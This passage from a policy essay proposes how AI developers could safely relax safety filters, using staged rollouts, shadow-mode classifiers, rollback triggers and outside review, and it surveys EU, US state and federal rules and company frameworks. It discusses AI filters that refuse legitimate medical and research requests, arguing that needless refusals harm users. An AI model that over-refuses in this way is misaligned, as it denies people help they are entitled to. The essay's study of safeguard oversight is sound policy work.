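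The company publishes its plan and waits 14 days. In the first week, it lifts the filter for a randomly chosen 1% of users, so the chatbot answers about 2,000 of the 200,000 requests. The old filter still runs for these users but only records what it would have blocked, and reviewers read every one of those exchanges. All other users keep the filter and serve as the comparison group.

Shadow mode is practical even for a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a new classifier this way on real Claude traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and that it flagged 0.05% of queries. Shadow mode can also reveal faults before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that, on its first day in shadow mode, wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as a sign of made-up content. After a fix the same day, it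 flagged nothing for 26 days, which is good evidence that the fix worked but not that the monitor would catch a real problem.

The first week provides too few answers to show that harm is rare, but it can expose gross errors. If the chatbot gave a dangerously wrong dose in 1 of 500 answers, pharmacists who read all 2,000 would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one such error. Meta makes a similar distinction when it releases software. It applies changes in phases, compares the affected machines with unchanged ones, and in most cases reverses a bad change automatically. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that some checks should skip the smallest groups because they provide too little data to draw a conclusion.

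If the first week goes well, the chatbot answers 10% of the requests for three weeks, which gives 60,000 cases. The company chose 10% because its earlier review put the limit for a full release at 10 harmful requests a week, or 1 a week for a tenth of users. Even if harmful requests became ten times as common once people knew that the chatbot answered, that tenth would send no more than 10 a week. Reading 60,000 cases at a minute each takes 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about eight people over the three weeks.

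### A result that allows expansion

Suppose the reviewers find nothing harmful in the 60,000 cases. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 1 harmful request in 20,000, or 1 in 16,000 after allowing for the fifth of harmful cases that reviewers may miss. At full release, there could be up to 12.5 harmful requests a week, over the limit of 10. If the chatbot answers half of all requests, or 100,000 a week, the maximum is about 6. The company can therefore expand to half of its users but not yet to all of them.

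It writes the rule for every possible count before the stage begins:

| Harmful cases found in 60,000 | Upper limit per week if the chatbot answers half of all requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | Expand to half |
| 1 | 9.9 | Expand to half |
| 2 | 13 | Stay at 10% and collect more cases |
| 3 | 16 | Stay at 10% and collect more cases |
| 4 or more | 19 or more | Restore the filter |

Lifting the refusal for half of all requests for one week provides another 100,000 cases. If the reviewers find nothing harmful in those either, the upper limit for a full release is 7.5 harmful cases a week, and the company can lift the refusal for everyone. The process takes seven weeks, including the notice period, which is slow for a software company but short enough to finish within the life of a typical model. The company should keep the same model in both groups throughout.

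Ordinary rollout methods are often too lenient for relaxing a safeguard. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that widens a release as long as it detects no significant difference from the comparison group. This works well for app crashes, which are frequent enough to measure quickly. But a small trial would nearly always miss a change in a harm as rare as 1 in 20,000, so the release would expand because of a lack of data. The system's practice of limiting each rollout to a single feature is still worth copying, because it lets developers know what caused a problem.

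### A result that restores the filter

The company also fixes its rollback triggers in advance. During the three weeks at 10%, it will restore the old filter for everyone if any of these happens:

- the reviewers find a fourth harmful request that the chatbot answered
- they find a seventh dangerously wrong dose, which would mean more than 1 in 10,000 answers
- the company confirms that an answer contributed to a death or serious injury
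- the logs or the reviewers' results are missing for a full day

Suppose the fourth harmful case appears on the twelfth day. The company turns the filter back on that day, even though it had planned to leave it off for nine more days. By then the chatbot has answered about 34,000 requests. If the reviewers catch 80% of harmful cases, about five people have received an answer they should not have had. If the company had released the change to everyone at the start, about 50 people would have received one.

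The company then studies the four cases. If all four people had falsely claimed to be nurses, for instance, it could stop accepting such claims and try again. It would have to start at 1% with a new count, because the earlier cases came from a different configuration.

The trigger of four is a compromise, since a lower one would catch more real problems but also stop more harmless changes. If harmful requests were three times as common as the company's limit, the trigger would have a 93% probability of firing within the three weeks. At exactly the limit, the probability would be 22%, and at a fifth of the limit it would be below 1%. Because the count can only go up, the company can check it every day without raising the probability of a false alarm above these figures.

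Triggers have to be based on measurements of the harm the safeguard addressed. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update tracked whether users liked the model, and a flattering model did well. A person planning an overdose might also be satisfied with an accurate answer.

Developers should also set few triggers, and these should rarely fire without cause. At Meta, engineers stopped investigating checks that raised too many false alarms, and the company spent a year reducing its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. As KL and colleagues describe, engineers can now replay a proposed check against 30 days of old data to see when it would have fired. An AI developer could test its triggers the same way on requests from before the rollout. Missing data needs its own trigger because a broken log looks the same as a week without harm.

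### Scheduled reviews

After the full release, the company should keep the old filter in shadow mode until its next scheduled review. Otherwise it would lose its record of harmful requests, as the FDA lost its record of blood counts when the clozapine programme ended. A filter like Anthropic's newer one accounts for about 1% of computing costs, so the company could keep running it on all traffic. If the filter accounted for over 20%, the company could run it on a random sample.

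Under the proposal, the developer reviews every safeguard every six months and whenever it releases a new model. Without a fixed interval, the developer might never ask whether a restriction still makes sense. At Meta, checks gradually stopped measuring what they were meant to measure, because the services changed daily while the engineers' attention moved elsewhere. Most engineers never changed the default checks. An AI company that copies its restrictions from one model to the next could easily end up with restrictions that no longer serve their purpose.

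A new model needs its own review because it may be more dangerous than the last one, or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The developer should also recheck any safeguards it relaxed for earlier models. For example, letting a model look for software flaws may be reasonable at first but reckless once a successor can reliably turn the flaws it finds into attacks.

*SAGE* gives each authorisation an expiry date, after which the operator has to apply again. Restrictions can expire too. If removing a safeguard would need only a record, the safeguard should end on its review date unless someone gives a reason to renew it. If removing it would need notice, the developer should publish how the safeguard burdens its users and how many requests in a sample of blocked cases were harmful. When that number is below the margin, the developer should have to start a staged rollout within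 three months. This rule would have required a staged rollout for the medicine-dose filter even if no product manager had proposed changing it.

Safeguards against the most serious dangers should never expire automatically. But at each review, the developer should report how many legitimate researchers it has turned away and what alternative it offers them. An outside reviewer should check whether the original reasons for the safeguard still hold, because otherwise the researchers facing the heaviest restrictions would have the least chance of getting them lifted.

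A developer with 60 safeguards would have 120 scheduled reviews a year, or two to three a week, and many of them would take only minutes. When it releases a new model, it can rerun its automated tests on all 60 and ask people to examine only the safeguards whose results changed by more than a preset amount.

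## What current AI rules require, and what regulators should add

No company has to follow the standard proposed above, and none of the main AI rules in Europe or the United States contains a procedure like the FDA's for relaxing a safeguard. These rules apply to such a change only indirectly, when it alters a model, undermines the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable, or conflicts with the developer's published safety framework. The developer usually decides whether any of these has happened.

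### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report justifies the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, describes every safety mitigation and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.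 If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

This could be a strict rule for relaxing a safeguard, but it leaves the developer to judge whether a change is material. A company that believes a looser filter is safe will probably also conclude that its original justification still holds. The rule also refers to changes to a model. Retraining a model to refuse less often is clearly such a change, but a company can loosen a separate classifier without touching the model. Under the code's introductory recitals, developers should consider surrounding software that affects how well mitigations work, which supports applying the rule to the classifier too. A developer could still rely on the rule's wording to exclude it.

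The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of its completion, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The Office does not have to approve the change, which may reach users before anyone there has read the report. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. A developer could argue that loosening an external filter changes none of these.

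The code offers little help to users who face a needless safeguard. One recital encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but no measure requires them to count the harmless requests they block. The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

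### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A filter on medicine doses would therefore fall outside the law, even though a wrong dose could kill someone.

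The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must include general restrictions on the model's use and a summary of its risk assessments. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may not learn the reasons until a month after the change.

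SB 53 also makes the framework enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that has promised a particular biology filter can't drop it while the promise stands, but it can rewrite the promise and explain the change afterward. The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since these are harder to break.

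California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act has the same reporting duties and 30-day rule, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office that can consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to require notice of relaxed safeguards without a new statute, but making developers wait for approval would be much harder to justify.

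Both laws can fail to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, and more efficient training makes such models more likely. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The enacted law only requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors.

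The federal government may try to weaken these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to preempt or penalise burdensome state rules on AI, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The American federal framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that section 3 has national security agencies build a classified test of cyber capabilities and lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government then has up to 30 days to assess the model before the developer shares it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the order bars officials from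 turning the review into a compulsory licence.

Because the review comes before release, it does not seem to cover loosening a filter on a model already in use. Outsiders can't be sure, because the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the details that had not been disclosed to outsiders.

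The government also has export controls, which are not voluntary. In June it used them against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were offline for 18 days according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 only after the government agreed. In effect, the relaxation needed prior approval, but there was no published test that Anthropic could try to meet. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the administration for relying on broad discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that the administration's case-by-case interventions have created major uncertainty. Officials can act quickly this way, which matters in an emergency. But a developer can't gather the right evidence for an unknown standard, and its competitors can't tell whether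 it got special treatment.

### What company frameworks allow

The companies' frameworks are more specific than the laws about lowering safeguards, mainly because the companies anticipate careless competitors. For example, OpenAI sets conditions for responding to a rival's weaker safeguards, and Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in its February 2025 framework. The company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set no test for deciding this. The framework also allowed it to update a model's safeguards after release as its understanding of the threats changed. By November 2025 the company had moved to version 3.0, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

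These clauses have a sensible purpose, since a careful company can't protect anyone if it loses all its customers to a careless one. But they also limit the protection SB 53 provides, because a developer that lowers its safeguards under such a clause is still following its framework and would not face the penalty for breaking it.

| Rule | What the developer must provide | When | Outside approval |
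|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | New risk assessment and report, if a change to the model materially undermines its justification | Before release; the AI Office gets the report within five business days of completion | None |
| SB 53 | Public report on a substantially modified model; justification for a changed framework | Report by release; justification up to 30 days after the change | None |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same two documents | The same | None |
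| US federal framework | Access to new models; detailed terms unpublished | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Voluntary on paper, but the government controlled the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | Public acknowledgement, if it lowers requirements because of a competitor | No fixed notice period | None |
| Anthropic | Account of noteworthy changes in its next Risk Report | Often months after the change | None; its own board and trust approve some reports |
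| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Updated internal safety case | After release, as threats change | None |

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Prior review would close many of these gaps, but it could be very slow for a filter that a company adjusts every few weeks. The FDA had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the software can easily be such a change. In December 2022 Congress authorised the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

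The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the modifications, which lists the specific changes, such as retraining the software to work with another type of scanner
- a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others

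If a modified version fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan or to the plan itself generally need a new application. The FDA may require the manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

Caption Guidance, software that guides people in taking ultrasound images of the heart, was an early device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the 2022 law. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged almost 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that identifies which future changes could significantly affect safety, and gives the tests and acceptance criteria for changes within its scope. An average score would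 be a poor acceptance criterion, because retraining could improve the guidance for one view of the heart but worsen it for another.

### A plan for an AI filter

Regulators could let AI developers file similar plans for safeguards in the highest of the three classes proposed above, which requires outside review. For example, a company that launches a model with a very broad biology filter could propose in its plan to narrow the filter up to three times in six months, allowing more questions about medicine and coursework while still blocking work on dangerous viruses.

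The reviewer keeps a set of 2,000 harmful requests that the company has never seen. Each new version of the filter passes only if the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is below 1.5%, so it can miss at most 20 of the 2,000. Getting past the remaining protections must also take skilled testers at least 80% as many hours as before. If the new version passes both tests, the company can release it the next day and publish the results. If it misses more than 20 requests, the company has to improve it or apply for a full review.

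An AI plan needs two precautions that a plan for ultrasound software doesn't. First, the reviewer should add new attacks to the tests before each change, because attackers will look for whatever the fixed tests leave out, which nobody does with ultrasound software. Second, the plan should lapse when the company replaces the model, unless the reviewer confirms that the new model is no more dangerous in biology than the old one.

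Advance plans would also answer one of the better objections to regulating the relaxation of safeguards, which is that developers may avoid adding cautious safeguards if loosening them becomes difficult. For example, if Anthropic had expected to be stuck with Fable 5's first, very broad biology filter, it might have launched with a weaker one. With a plan, a company can start cautiously, knowing what results will allow it to loosen the safeguard later.

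### Proposed powers for regulators

The following powers are proposals, and no regulator currently has all of them for AI:

| Proposed power | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Notice for the middle class of change | The developer files its plan with the regulator 14 days before it starts |
| Prior review for the highest class | The safeguard stays until an approved reviewer accepts the evidence |
| Public summary | The developer publishes what will change, for whom, the estimated harm and the chosen margin |
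| Access to logs | The regulator can inspect samples of blocked and newly answered requests |
| Report on results | The developer reports 30 days and six months after the full release |
| Easing of needless safeguards | The regulator can order a review of a safeguard and, in limited cases, its relaxation |

The developer would not need permission for a change in the middle class. The regulator could pause the change during the 14-day notice period, but only with written reasons and for at most another 14 days. Without such a limit, a notice requirement could easily become a slow licensing system.

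Regulators could apply SB 53's redaction rule to the public summary. Under that rule, a developer that removes sensitive details must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

Access to logs is more difficult because they contain private conversations. Inspectors could read them on the company's premises with names removed. The regulator should choose the sample, since a developer could choose a flattering one. If 1 in 20,000 newly answered requests is harmful, an inspector who reads a random sample of 500 has only a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Inspectors would learn more by adding 200 known harmful requests to the company's own review and counting how many its reviewers catch. No logs exist for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, so the developer should at least count how often the old filter, running in shadow mode, would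 have blocked their requests.

Existing laws require reports of serious incidents. Under the European Commission's code, for example, a developer normally has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. But relaxing a safeguard may cause many small harms, none of which qualifies as a serious incident. Developers should also have to report rates of harmful answers, even when the rate is zero, and compare them with the margin they chose in advance. The law should explicitly require these figures, so that a regulator can penalise a developer for leaving them out. The FDA could not impose penalties for leaving out data it had only requested.

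### Ordering a needless safeguard eased

The FDA can order a manufacturer to simplify a safety programme purely to reduce the burden on health care. AI regulators need a similar power, because a rule that requires review only of relaxations will gradually push developers towards more restriction. If a filter blocks a toxicologist's work, the toxicologist should be able to ask the regulator to review the filter.

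The power should be narrower than the FDA's, however, because the FDA imposes the restrictions on drug manufacturers, while AI developers choose most of their own. A developer may not let its model write erotica because it doesn't want to sell it, and a regulator has no good reason to interfere. In the United States, a developer could also argue that forcing its model to answer would violate its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has treated some decisions about what content to show as protected expression, but it has not settled whether that protection covers a chatbot's refusals.

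Under this proposal, the regulator could order a relaxation only when the government had required or requested the safeguard. If a developer adopted the safeguard on its own and cites safety as the reason, the regulator could require the developer to publish, within 60 days, how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks and what evidence supports keeping it. The developer could also offer the affected profession vetted access. If the regulator orders a relaxation and someone is injured, the regulator should have to answer publicly for the order, and the developer should not be penalised for obeying it.

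### Who could do the reviews

Governments have some capable testers. CAISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before its return, and the UK's AISI regularly attacks frontier models. These testers can also see classified information about biological and cyber threats, which most private reviewers can't. But they depend on companies for access, and their governments have commercial and military interests in AI.

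Anthropic and OpenAI have recently arranged for private evaluators to work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

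An embedded evaluator could be very useful when a company relaxes a safeguard, because it might see the proposal early, hear employees' objections and check whether the evidence file omits an unfavourable test. An outsider who receives only the finished file would struggle to do this. At OpenAI, though, an evaluator could review a relaxation only if the agreed scope included it.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. A bank can't send its examiners away, because their powers come from the law, while an AI company grants evaluators access by agreement. Neither announcement gives the evaluators authority to stop a change. Redactions could also remove a figure that readers need, such as a filter's miss rate. A regulator could fix this by receiving the full report at the same time as the company and deciding disputes over redactions.

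The EU code sets a stricter limit on delay. It requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers normally can't delay publishing the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. That limit works well for ordinary research, but someone deciding whether to relax a safeguard needs the findings before the change, so a reviewer's conclusion should be public on the day the change starts.

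METR's presence at both companies helps its staff compare how the two handle similar decisions, but it also suggests that few organisations can do this work. If regulators required prior review now, a handful of groups might end up reviewing every major developer, and a blind spot at one of them could affect the whole industry.

### Cost and delay

The number of developers involved is probably small. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter said they assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose ten companies each make 20 changes a year that need notice and four that need outside review. If each review takes three people 30 working days, the 40 reviews take 3,600 working days, or a year's work for about 16 full-time staff. Half a day for each of the 200 notices adds less than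 one more. At $300,000 per employee, the total is about $5 million a year, or $500,000 per company. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

Regulators may find it harder to recruit the right people than to pay for them. The European experts recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and changing its recruitment rules, because the usual government process was too slow to attract leading specialists. They cited the UK's AISI, which pays far above normal government salaries, as a model.

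The delay may burden users more than the expense of hiring reviewers. A 30-day review takes up a third of the life of a model that lasts three months. That wait is tolerable when the safeguard limits help with dangerous viruses, but it is a heavy burden when the safeguard limits answers about medical symptoms. Regulators could shorten the delay by approving plans in advance, running reviews while the developer does its own tests, and accepting the same evidence file in several jurisdictions. California already allows companies to meet its incident reporting duty by following an approved federal standard, and it could do the same for relaxed safeguards.

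Licensing could also face constitutional limits when a company wants to release a model for download. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though nobody knows whether weights count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that a film censor decide quickly, that a court promptly review the decision, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. Quick decisions and prompt court review would improve any review process, but putting the burden of proof on the censor conflicts with the rule proposed above, under which the developer has to convince the reviewer. If courts treated weights as speech, an American regulator might have to prove the danger itself, and would need the power to run its own tests before release.

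### Small developers and regulatory capture

A small company can build a dangerous biology model, so exempting it from prior review because of its size would make little sense. Regulators could help it comply instead. The EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. A regulator could also run the safety tests itself at no charge. For changes in the middle class, a company with a few thousand users could file a short notice and skip the 14-day wait, since a mistake would affect far fewer people.

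Large companies may welcome expensive rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Regulators could protect smaller companies by basing fees on revenue. New York will divide its office's costs among large developers, though the law specifies only pro rata shares. Developers should pay the regulator, which then assigns the reviewer, because a reviewer hired directly by a developer has a reason to please that developer.

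Companies can capture reviewers without bribing them. Reviewers who work in a company's offices every day may come to share its assumptions, and some will hope for a job there. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the job before they can work for a bank they examined. AI reviewers should have a similar waiting period and be reassigned to a different company every two or three years, even though each move loses some knowledge of the company's systems.

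A regulator can also be too strict, refusing every relaxation to avoid blame. It should therefore publish each year how many changes it approved, delayed and refused, how many approved changes developers later reversed, and how many harmless requests remained blocked because of its refusals. If it refused 30 of 40 proposals and none of the ten it approved caused measurable harm, it is probably asking for too much evidence. It is probably asking for too little if developers had to reverse five of those ten.
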